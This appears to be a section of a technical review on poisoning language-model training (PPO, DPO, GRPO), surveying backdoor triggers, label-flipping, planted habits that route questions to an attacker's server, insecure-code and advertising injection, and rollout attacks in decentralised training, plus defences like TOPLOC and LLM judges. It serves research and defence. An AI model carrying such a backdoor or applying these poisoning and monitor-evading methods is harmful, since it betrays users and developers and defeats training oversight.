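### Why the backdoor works on new prompts

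When the attack succeeded, the trigger also worked on subjects that the poisoned prompts had not covered. To find out why, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the same data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, these models did not acquire a universal backdoor, and Rando and Tramèr conclude that the reinforcement-learning stage makes the backdoor general.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of particular harmful texts after particular prompts. In PPO, the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, and it gives refusals a low score on triggered prompts. Many different prompts then push the policy in the same direction, and reversing the usual behaviour whenever the trigger appears is a simple rule that works for all of them.

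However, reinforcement learning does not seem to be necessary for creating universal backdoors. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) produced them with DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO both learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, so universal backdoors may depend on this contrast.

The developers in Rando and Tramèr's scenario reuse the annotators' prompts for PPO, don't check the labels, and let the person who writes a prompt also rank its answers. All three choices favour the attacker. Having a different annotator rank the answers would make the attack harder. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not help much, because a harmlessness dataset is supposed to contain them.

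The answers in Anthropic's dataset came from other models, so Rando and Tramèr could not choose prompts and answers to suit the Llama 2 models they attacked, which also put the attacker at a disadvantage. They caution that the attack might behave differently in a project that collects preferences on its own model's answers during training.

### Attacks that need no special trigger word

Making a model's answers longer is less conspicuous than making it harmful, but it still costs users money because providers commonly charge by the token. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to lengthen a PPO-trained model's answers by flipping preference labels, without changing the prompts or answers in the data. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get similar safety scores from an unpoisoned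 reward model, then flips the labels of those with the greatest difference in length. The flips therefore reward length while doing little damage to safety.

Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with a safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons. When RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. When they instead flipped random pairs in which the shorter answer had won, only 57% were longer. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. A 13B model gave similar results. On OPT-6.7B, an older model that also responded badly to RLHF on the original labels, only half the answers became longer.

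RankPoison failed with 1% of the preference data poisoned and needed at least 3%. Even at 5%, the reward model changed only modestly. It scored the longer answer higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%, so it had only lost its slight bias toward short answers. PPO still turned this into a clear change in behaviour, probably because the policy can write a little more in response to almost any prompt. PPO has fewer chances to reinforce a harmful answer that the policy rarely generates. Longer PPO training strengthened the effect, as it did for the jailbreak backdoor.

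However, a strongly poisoned reward model does not guarantee a strongly poisoned policy. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. The one-pass model had the strongest preference for long answers, but the policy trained on it wrote the shortest answers of the three.

They also planted a backdoor using a common question word as the trigger. On questions that opened with the word, 70% of the answers were longer than the baseline model's, compared with 54% on other prompts. The difference is much less clear than with an artificial trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to write any prompts. Ordinary users often ask such questions, so the trigger would probably appear in the PPO prompts even if the developers took them from elsewhere.

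The main practical obstacle to RankPoison is that it searches the whole preference dataset, which a single annotator would not normally see. The unpoisoned reward model it uses is less essential, since 76% of answers were longer when a public moderation model replaced it.

An attacker who can add new comparisons to a public dataset has more freedom, because the answers can contain whatever the attacker wants to promote. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. The model was trained with Best-of-N instead of PPO. Best-of-N generates several answers to each prompt (32 in this case), keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on those answers. The researchers repeated this three times with FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model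 from Google.

Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two datasets, adding 3,500 comparisons to one (1% of its size) and 2,000 to the other (4.6%). They also put the promotional answers into the supervised fine-tuning data. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions kept increasing and reached at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. Positive mentions were easier to produce. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for them, at least 95% of the final answers contained one, often where the subject was unrelated to the question. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to limit these mentions.

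These experiments also show how strong each stage of the poisoning had to be. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model ranked the promotional answer above the originally preferred one in at least 82.8% of test pairs. Every attack succeeded in which the fine-tuned model already produced the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that frequency, the chance that at least one of 32 independent answers contains the mention is

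$$1-(1-0.053)^{32}\approx 0.82.$$

If the policy produces the behaviour in only 0.1% of its responses, the chance that a best-of-N batch contains it is only 3%. The reward model can't select the behaviour unless the policy produces it, and the same is true in PPO. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to be vulnerable too, but they did not test it. Their success rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve against PPO with a KL penalty, because their procedure has no explicit term that pulls the model back toward its starting point.

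### Triggers that work in new wording

A fixed trigger word is useful only to someone who knows it. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted a backdoor that activates when an angry user makes a violent request, however the user expresses the anger. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of angry phrases and converted each into a numerical representation. They then grouped similar phrases and used the most central phrase in each group as a trigger. They reasoned that phrases with similar representations affect training in similar ways, so training on a central phrase should make many similar phrases work as triggers too, even if they never appear in the data.

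Most of their experiments used DPO. With 1% poisoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests that came with angry phrases from outside the training data. A model poisoned with a fixed word gave harmful answers to 48% of the same kind of prompt.

They also tested PPO on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are newer than the models Rando and Tramèr used. At 1% poisoning, 57% and 66% of the models' answers to requests with new angry phrases were harmful, respectively. With a fixed trigger word, about 62% of each model's answers were harmful when the request contained that word. These results seem to contradict the 5% threshold for PPO.

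Part of the difference may come from where Dutta and colleagues placed the poison. They poisoned only prompts with violent intent, and found 8,578 of them. Poisoning 1% of the whole dataset therefore meant poisoning about 425 entries, or about 5% of the violent prompts. Rando and Tramèr had already found that a narrower target lowers the poisoning threshold.

The headline figures also overstate the trigger's effect. Dutta and colleagues do not report results for an unpoisoned model. The closest substitute is the PPO models poisoned with the fixed word, which gave harmful answers to 42% and 44% of violent requests containing angry phrases that were absent from their training data. Compared with those rates, either kind of trigger raises the share of harmful answers by roughly 15 to 22 percentage points. Their figure for unintended harm doesn't establish the size of the effect, because it combines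 50 violent requests with 150 requests from a helpfulness dataset.

### Is PPO harder to poison than DPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that DPO is more vulnerable to poisoned preference data than PPO. They used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on the same Anthropic dataset as Rando and Tramèr, with the same kind of backdoor. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to implant the backdoor, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

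The comparison between PPO and DPO is uneven because the two attackers had different resources. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on the clean data, then poisoned the pairs it ranked most confidently. To do this, an attacker would need access to the data and to a very similar model, since the most useful pairs to poison for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs at random, they had to poison about 4 to 5% of them for DPO, the same as for PPO.

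The experiments also differed in training time. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, poisoning the chosen 0.5% gave a score of 3.42, about the same as the 3.43 from poisoning a random 4%. After two passes, the chosen 0.5% gave only 2.09, slightly above the 1.99 from a random 0.5%. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold for PPO comes from a single pass.

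Rando and Tramèr tried choosing the most extreme pairs, but Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that this did not make the attack on PPO more efficient. They suspect that PPO's two stages protect it. The reward-model results only partly support this. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the extreme pairs damaged the reward model less than random ones did (49.1% accuracy on triggered prompts, against 42.5%), so selection had no advantage even before PPO began. At 3%, the extreme pairs did more damage (29.0% against 38.2%), and the PPO stage seems to have filtered out that gain.

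Pathmanathan and colleagues leave to future research an efficient method for selecting which pairs to poison under PPO. RankPoison shows that such methods exist for some aims, since the flips it selected were clearly more effective than random ones under PPO. It selects pairs by length, the quality the attacker wants to increase, whereas the extreme pairs for the jailbreak attack were those with the largest gap in a clean reward model's scores.

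Dutta and colleagues compare the two algorithms more directly, using the same models, data and poisoning rates for both. The table shows the share of answers to violent requests that were harmful. The fixed-word tests used the word itself, and the angry-phrase tests used new phrases.

| Model and poisoning rate | Fixed word, DPO | Fixed word, PPO | New angry phrases, DPO | New angry phrases, PPO |
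|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemma-2B, 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 68.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 80.0% | 70.3% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

PPO has the lower percentage in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 to 7 points. With 200 test prompts, each percentage has a sampling error of about 3 points, so each gap is weak evidence on its own, although their consistency makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Dutta and colleagues reused the attack settings that had worked best against DPO, and settings chosen for PPO might have narrowed the gap. PPO may well be somewhat harder to poison, but these results don't support a tenfold difference.

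The type of attack matters more than the algorithm. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels to make a DPO model generally harmful, even when they selected which pairs to flip. Such an attack has to overcome all the honest labels that favour harmless answers. Few honest labels oppose longer answers or brand mentions so directly, which helps explain why attacks promoting those needed only 1 to 5%.

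### The cheapest set of false labels

Experiments with particular attacks can't show how few flips would be enough, because a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the minimum for a simplified reward model. It describes each answer by a list of $n$ fixed features and learns only a weight for each feature. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and let the label $t_i$ be 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss ends when the weights $w$ satisfy

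$$\sum_i\big(t_i-\sigma(w^\top d_i)\big)\,d_i=0.$$

The labels enter this equation only through the sum $\sum_i t_i d_i$, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. For example, suppose a reward model has a single feature, and three pairs have a difference of 1 while a fourth has a difference of 3. Flipping the fourth label changes the sum as much as flipping the other three together, so the attacker needs one flip instead of three.

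In general, the attacker starts from some successful attack that changes the labels by $a_i$ and looks for cheaper changes $\zeta_i$:

$$\min_\zeta\ \sum_i|\zeta_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\zeta_i d_i=\sum_i a_i d_i,\qquad 0\le t_i+\zeta_i\le 1.$$

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The solution may contain fractions, which the attacker then rounds to whole flips. Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the cost. Let $v$ be the part of the original changes $a$ that affects the reward model, which is the projection of $a$ onto the space spanned by the features. Every valid $\zeta$ has the same projection, so $v^\top\zeta=\|v\|_2^2$. Since $v^\top\zeta$ can't exceed the largest entry of $v$ times the total change, it follows that

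$$\sum_i|\zeta_i|\ \ge\ \frac{\|v\|_2^2}{\max_i|v_i|}.$$

A dataset with many more preference pairs than the reward model has features contains more redundancy, so an attacker can achieve the same effect with fewer changes to the data. In simulations, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. With more features, a given attack requires more changes, provided that the larger feature set can express everything the smaller one could.

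Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to RankPoison's flips and trained three language models with DPO. The method removed 20 to 30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8 to 13% on one of 73,907 pairs. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer pairs than most of the models had features. Removing flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the full attack made the answers of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, 55% longer than normal, but with 30% fewer flips they were only 27% longer.

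For PPO, the calculation covers only the poisoning of the reward model. It assumes the policy then reaches the optimum for that model, but Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that it often does not. It also assumes that the attacker sees the whole dataset and that the features stay fixed, whereas developers normally train the entire reward model.

### Shares or absolute numbers?

Researchers usually state these thresholds as percentages. If a developer had ten times as much data as Rando and Tramèr used, an attacker would need about 21,000 false labels if the threshold is 5% of the data, but still only 2,100 if it is a fixed number. The table compares the attacks by both percentage and number of false labels.

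| Source and algorithm | Aim | Pairs in dataset | False pairs | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO | Jailbreak with a fixed word | 42,500 | 2,100 | 5% | Lowest rate that worked in one pass |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | Longer answers | 330,000 | 9,900 | 3% | Lowest rate that worked |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | Longer answers | about 42,500 | 2,100 | 5% | 69% of answers longer |
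| Dutta and colleagues, PPO | Jailbreak with angry phrases | 42,500 | 425 | 1% | 57% and 66% of answers harmful |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Best-of-N | Positive mentions | 349,000 | 3,500 | 1% | At least 95% of answers for 4 of 6 subjects |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Best-of-N | Positive mentions | 44,000 | 2,000 | 4.6% | At least 95% of answers for 6 of 6 subjects |

For attacks without a trigger, theory suggests that success depends on the share of false labels rather than their number. In Kusaka and colleagues' model, honest and false labels concern the same features and so affect the same weights, which means an attacker needs ten times as many false labels when there are ten times as many honest ones. Wang and colleagues' results fit this. At a 5% poisoning rate, RankPoison worked about equally well on two datasets, although it flipped eight times as many labels in one as in the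 other.

A trigger that appears only in the poisoned pairs is different, because no honest label contradicts what the reward model learns about it. The number of poisoned pairs may therefore matter more than their share of the data in reward model training, which would explain how 212 pairs could do so much damage. Rando and Tramèr cite an earlier attack on supervised instruction tuning that needed only around 100 examples. In the PPO stage, the share probably matters again, because it determines how often the trigger appears among prompts that teach the policy to refuse.

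Rando and Tramèr also conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The policy was trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in two passes at 3% and about 2,100 in one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was stronger at 5%. However, the reward model was also more thoroughly poisoned at 5%, which could explain the difference by itself. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add honest data while keeping the number of false labels constant, and none of these PPO experiments did that.

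## Can training be steered when the reward is computed correctly?

Training can be steered even when the reward is computed correctly, at least with GRPO. RLVR often has no reward model for an attacker to corrupt, but the checking program usually tests only the final result, while training reinforces everything the model wrote to reach it. Researchers have exploited this with poisoned prompts, habits planted in the model before reinforcement learning, and answers from untrusted machines. They tested all of these attacks with GRPO, so the tests don't show how far the results apply to PPO.

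### Why unwanted text shares the reward

Blagoev and colleagues trace the weakness to GRPO's use of one number for a whole answer. Without clipping and the KL penalty, the contribution of answer $y_i$ to the update is proportional to

$$\hat A_i\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

so the advantage $\hat A_i$ scales the gradient of every token alike. If an answer to an arithmetic problem opens with an advertisement and ends with the right number, a positive advantage makes the advertisement more likely along with the calculation.

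For the advertisement to spread, answers that contain it have to earn more than answers that don't. Suppose a share $q$ of a group contains some unwanted content $c$, and let $\bar r_c$ and $\bar r_{\neg c}$ be the average rewards with and without it. The average advantage of the answers that contain it is then

$$\frac{(1-q)\,(\bar r_c-\bar r_{\neg c})}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of 12 answers in which three contain the advertisement and are all correct, while three of the other nine are correct. The group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each answer with the advertisement has an advantage of 1. The others average −1/3.

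Training reinforced the advertisement even though the checker made no mistake and the advertisement didn't help solve the problem. The advertisement only had to appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. This effect disappears once answers with and without the advertisement succeed equally often.

Rewarding individual steps would not necessarily solve the problem. Blagoev and colleagues point out that such rewards are based on particular features of a solution and don't cover every word.

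### Prompts that make refusal costly

Someone who supplies only prompts can steer training, even though the policy writes the answers and the checker scores them correctly. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a jailbreak backdoor this way. Each of their poisoned prompts combines an ordinary task, such as a maths problem, with a harmful request and a long block of instructions that acts as the trigger. The prompt is built so that a model that refuses the request also fails to deliver the solution and gets no reward, while an answer that complies and solves the problem gets full marks.

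Training can reinforce compliance with harmful requests only if the policy sometimes complies. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do comply if asked often enough, because safety training makes harmful answers rare but doesn't eliminate them. GRPO also needs rewards to vary, since a group of answers that all earn the same reward produces no update. The researchers therefore tried candidate prompts on several open models and kept those with the most mixed results. Without this selection, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 43%.

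They added 200 poisoned prompts to about 8,000 maths problems and trained five models with GRPO. Across maths, science and programming, the 200 prompts made up about 2% of the data on average. The table gives the results for maths.

| Model | Harmful answers before training | After clean training | After poisoned training | Maths accuracy, clean training | Maths accuracy, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
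| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9% | 38.1% |

Neither maths accuracy nor the safety score on prompts without the trigger would have revealed the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, that safety score was 33.2 after poisoned training and 33.5 after clean training.

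Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, so their success rate can be much higher than the share of individual answers that are harmful. A rate of 67.1% is possible even if only 13% of answers are harmful, since $1-0.87^8\approx0.67$. Their average harmfulness score for the 7B model rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which suggests that the true share is well above 13% but well below two thirds.

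Some of the effect comes from the trigger's wording. On three jailbreak benchmarks, adding the trigger to harmful requests raised the untrained 7B model's average success rate from 14% to 23%. The backdoored model reached 65% on the same requests, so training accounts for most of the rise.

Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned prompts constant, which the PPO experiments on preference data did not do. The attack's success rate stayed about the same, so the number of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their share in this setting. This fits their set-up, in which five passes over the data and eight answers per prompt produce 8,000 triggered rollouts from 200 poisoned prompts, regardless of the amount of clean data. GRPO also compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so rewards on clean problems aren't used to calculate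 the poisoned prompts' advantages.

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers needed fewer examples than RLVR to plant a backdoor, but the backdoor generalised less well. On kinds of harmful behaviour absent from the training data, the attack succeeded 39% of the time in a 3B model backdoored with 200 fine-tuning examples, compared with 82% in one backdoored through RLVR. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar difference between fine-tuning and PPO. Longer reasoning didn't help the model ignore the trigger. In a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the attack succeeded 83% of the time with short chains of reasoning and 87% with the longest.

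The attack's main practical weakness is its visibility. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the long trigger is easier to detect than a single word. A harmful request also stands out in a maths dataset, unlike in the harmlessness data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned. Searching the prompts for such requests would probably expose this version of the attack.

### Habits planted before reinforcement learning

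In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning and left the data for the later reinforcement learning untouched. The poisoning trained the model to send a user's question to a server the attacker controlled and to use the reply in its answer. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers, so a developer would be unlikely to notice.

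The researchers then ran ordinary GRPO on clean problems. The server returned correct answers, so rollouts that called it received higher rewards than those in which the model tried to solve the problem itself. The rate at which the models called the server rose to 40–98% on training prompts and to 13–30% on questions from datasets that neither training stage had used. The two main models were Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small commercial model.

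In the main run with Qwen3-8B, the recorded rate was zero for the first 144 updates and close to 100% by update 300. At the batch size listed for this model, 64 answers per update, a behaviour with a probability of 0.2% appears about once every eight updates, so early progress is slow and erratic. Each increase then gives GRPO more examples to reinforce. If only answers that called the server earned a reward, the $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ formula for their combined pull would give 0.04 at a rate of 0.2% and 0.4 at a rate of 20%.

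Lai and colleagues also measured the advantages directly. The average advantage of answers that called the server began to rise around update 80, before the calls became common, and peaked near 0.9. This supports the proposed mechanism. It also implies that some answers called the server while the recorded call rate was zero, so that rate is probably not exact.

A developer watching the reward would see a very successful run. In one experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of answers that called the server rose from 2% to 97%. The server's owner received the training questions and, after the model's release, would also receive users' questions.

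The attack needs several things to go right:

- The training environment must let the model run commands and reach the internet, and the server must stay online.
- The server must give better answers than the model. In these experiments it held the correct answer to every training and test question, which is the best case for an attacker.
- The fine-tuning data must partly resemble the reinforcement-learning data, so that the planted habit appears during training.
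- The habit must be strong enough for the policy to show it sometimes. A second Qwen3-8B checkpoint, with a poisoning rate of 2%, never began calling the server in 600 updates.

It is still unclear how much poisoned data is needed to steer training. Lai and colleagues describe 2% as the lower rate in this comparison, but an appendix gives the poisoned share as less than 1% of the fine-tuning data.

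Planting the habit took far fewer poisoned examples when it was tied to a trigger. A few dozen were enough for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 3,000 for a habit meant to appear on every prompt, and nine were enough for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference is probably due to the model's strong tendency to answer directly, which a triggered habit has to overcome on only a few prompts. During GRPO, Qwen3-8B's call rate rose from 1% to 30% on held-out prompts with the trigger and stayed at zero on those without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the final rates were about 73% with the trigger and about 7% without it. As in Rando and Tramèr's attack, the trigger has to occur in the reinforcement-learning prompts.

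#### Planting opinions and insecure code

The server can also change what the model writes after the model stops calling it. GRPO trains only on the model's own tokens, not on text returned by a tool, so Lai and colleagues had the server add a product recommendation to its correct answer and ask the model to copy it. Once Qwen3-8B had copied the text, the recommendation was part of a highly rewarded answer.

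On 103 new questions about 3D printers, the share of the model's answers that mentioned the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68%, while mentions of the brand it had previously mentioned most fell from 64% to 21%. When insecure code replaced the advertising, the share of vulnerable answers to new programming questions rose from 6% to 72%. Lai and colleagues counted only answers written without calling the server, so the model itself had learned to write the insecure code. In a control run without poisoned fine-tuning, the share of vulnerable answers stayed at 2%.

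Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertising and described the text as an apparent attempt to make it promote a product, so its safety training blocked this use of the attack. But it kept calling the server, because an ordinary request for an answer gave it no reason to refuse. Lai and colleagues caution that the model might not recognise subtler planted bias.

Automatic review of the rollouts worked poorly. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled rollouts, none of which contained a server call. Claude Haiku, used as an auditor with a prompt that the researchers had refined several times, flagged 22 rollouts, of which one was a real case (4.5% precision). Precision doesn't measure how many calls the auditor missed. Logging or blocking connections to unknown servers should be far more reliable against this attack, since every call leaves the training environment.

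### Answers from untrusted machines

In decentralised training, participants share the answers their computers generate. Besides the inserted phrase and the false arithmetic described earlier, Blagoev and colleagues tested attacks meant to make honest models import a software library that an attacker could control or write needlessly long answers. In the main tests, a quarter of the participants were malicious.

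Two defences have been tested. The first, a probability check, works when all participants train identical models. An honest participant runs each incoming answer through its own copy of the model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second is an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which checks answers for errors and irrelevant material. If it flags an answer, that answer's reward becomes zero.

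| Attack | Result in honest models without a defence | With the probability check | With the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Import of an outside library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | About 90% success | Not stopped | Succeeded until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Overlong answers | Answers more than twice as long | Not stopped | Not stopped |

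The library attack did worst partly because the models often solved the problem without the library's functions. The false arithmetic passed the probability check because a wrong digit can easily be among the 50 most likely tokens, even when the model would rarely choose it.

The malicious participants produced overlong answers by asking the shared model each question 80 times and submitting the longest of the highest-scoring answers. These escaped both defences because every token was one the model could plausibly have written, and the judge found the reasoning correct and relevant. The participants manipulated training by choosing among the model's own answers, which can't be detected from any single answer. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task, but a developer would have to know how much reasoning the task needs.

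The judge accepted only 4% of answers with the inserted phrase and 2% of those with false arithmetic, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions that came with the dataset. If it treats honest rollouts the same way, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to about 0.75. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters was more capable at the task and accepted 96% of the correct solutions, but it also accepted 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase, often without mentioning the phrase in its reasoning.

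Withholding the reference solutions from participants would not stop these attacks. Blagoev and colleagues repeated two of them with attackers who had no solutions and instead used the model's most common answer across several attempts. The attacks worked about as well as they had with the solutions.

### How INTELLECT-2 checked its volunteers

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a real training run of this kind. The company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model using GRPO and let outside volunteers generate the rollouts. It kept the weight updates and validation on machines it trusted.

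The main check was TOPLOC, a method for proving which model processed a text. While generating an answer, the volunteer's program records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them into a short code. A validator then runs the finished answer through the genuine model and compares the values. Validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation because the validator processes all the tokens at once. The comparison allows for small numerical differences between graphics cards.

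Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) report in *TOPLOC* that their method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. Its proofs take 258 bytes per 32 tokens. They warn that small changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. TOPLOC also can't verify which model chose the tokens. A cheaper model can write the answer, and the genuine model can then process it and produce a valid proof.

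Jaghouar and colleagues added further checks partly for this reason:

- Validators looked at the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Text from a different model tends to contain too many tokens that the genuine model considers very unlikely.
- An answer had to end at the length limit or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1, so volunteers couldn't save computing time by stopping early.
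- A fixed formula assigned the prompts, so volunteers couldn't pick easy ones.
- Reported rewards and advantages had to lie within set bounds.

Validators checked a random sample of the submissions. If a file failed, the system rejected it, penalised the volunteer and removed the machine from the pool. Even sparse checks can deter repeated cheating. If validators inspected one file in ten and always recognised a bad one, a volunteer who submitted 20 bad files would have a $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ chance of going undetected.

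The trusted machines also recalculated the token probabilities, so a volunteer could not distort the ratio $\rho$ by reporting false probabilities. The check on rewards was weaker, since a false reward of 1 was within the bounds and would pass.

These checks were mainly designed to catch volunteers who avoid work, and nobody has published a test of them against Blagoev and colleagues' attacks. An inserted phrase adds only a few improbable tokens to a long answer, so it might not change the overall distribution enough to fail. The longest of many genuine samples would pass both TOPLOC and the probability test. However, INTELLECT-2's reward included a length penalty, which Jaghouar and colleagues had introduced to let users control how long the model reasons. The penalty was 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed the requested length, so an answer 2,000 tokens too long would lose 0.6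 in reward. This should make the overlength attack much less effective.

Later systems use related proofs. The GRPO system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) stores a four-byte code for every token to show that a rollout came from the current checkpoint. *DiFR* (2025) instead replays the generation with the same random numbers. This addresses the choice of tokens more directly, because an honest volunteer can in principle produce only one answer from a given prompt, model and set of random numbers. For training, the system would also have to assign the random numbers, because volunteers who could choose them could still generate 80 answers and submit the longest.

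### What carries over to PPO

None of the three teams ran its attack on PPO with a value model. Guo and colleagues found it harder to plant a backdoor through PPO-based RLHF than through RLVR. But their comparison used Rando and Tramèr's method, in which the attacker first has to corrupt a reward model, so it shows little about how PPO would respond to poisoned prompts and a correct checker.

The theory gives PPO no general protection against poisoned prompts or planted habits. In both cases the policy generates the rollouts itself, so at $\lambda=1$, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the average update still favours behaviour that gets a higher reward. An accurate value model could even speed up the attack, because it would predict a low reward after a refusal and a high one after a call to the server, so the decisive tokens would receive most of the credit. When $\lambda$ is below 1,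 the result depends more on the value model's errors, and nobody has measured their effect in these attacks.

The KL penalty would slow the amplification of a planted habit, but how much depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose the policy calls the server in 0.2% of its answers, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the server is always right. On a problem that the model never solves without the server, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective calls it in about 1.5% of answers for $\beta=0.5$ and 98% for $\beta=0.1$. On a problem that the model solves in 44% of its attempts without the server, the share stays below 1% for any $\beta$, because correct answers without a call earn just as much. However, the same weights produce the answers to both problems, so a habit learned on hard problems may spread to easier ones. Lai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 with Qwen3-8B,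 and the habit took over. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable, but by this calculation many PPO runs use penalties too weak to contain such a habit on hard problems.

The usual argument about baselines does not hold for rollouts from outside machines, because the policy did not generate them. Suppose a quarter of the answers come from an attacker, open with a certain phrase and are always correct, while 40% of the honest answers are correct. Before the first word, an accurate value model predicts $0.25\cdot1+0.75\cdot0.4=0.55$. After the phrase it predicts 1, because every answer containing the phrase so far has been correct. With $\lambda=1$ and no normalisation, the phrase has an advantage of 0.45 and the rest of the answer has an advantage of zero. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give 0.45 to every token, including those in the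 useful reasoning, whereas the value model leaves credit only on the phrase.

Clipping might slow this attack. If it held each round's increase to a factor of 1.2, a phrase with a starting probability of one in a million would need about 72 rounds to reach 50%. In Blagoev and colleagues' runs, which did not use clipping, the inserted phrase took over within about 40 rounds. But clipping limits these increases only loosely, and it has no effect with a single update per batch. Guo and colleagues' attack succeeded with the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

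Outside language models, attackers may be able to steer PPO by changing the environment. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a malicious simulator that cannot see or alter the rewards. If the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action when a trigger appears, the simulator carries out random actions for a while. The agent then does badly at its real task, so its correctly calculated reward falls. PPO is among the algorithms they consider.

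Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for PPO on language models in *Echo Chamber*, though their experiments had no attacker. They trained small models from scratch on maths solutions in several recognisable formats, then applied PPO with a reward for correct answers. One format usually displaced the others within the first pass over the data. In one 150-million-parameter model, a format that began with 28% of the answers overtook one that began with 62%.

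PPO usually settled on the most accurate format. But when the researchers doubled the amount of one format in the pretraining data, PPO settled on that format even though another was more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in another format but didn't change which format dominated.

These results show that PPO can amplify one of a model's existing habits until it nearly replaces the others, even when every reward is correct. But the format that took over started at 28%, more than a hundred times as common as the server calls in Lai and colleagues' models. No one has yet tested whether PPO would also find and amplify a habit that appears in one answer out of 500.

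## How secure is the software that runs PPO?

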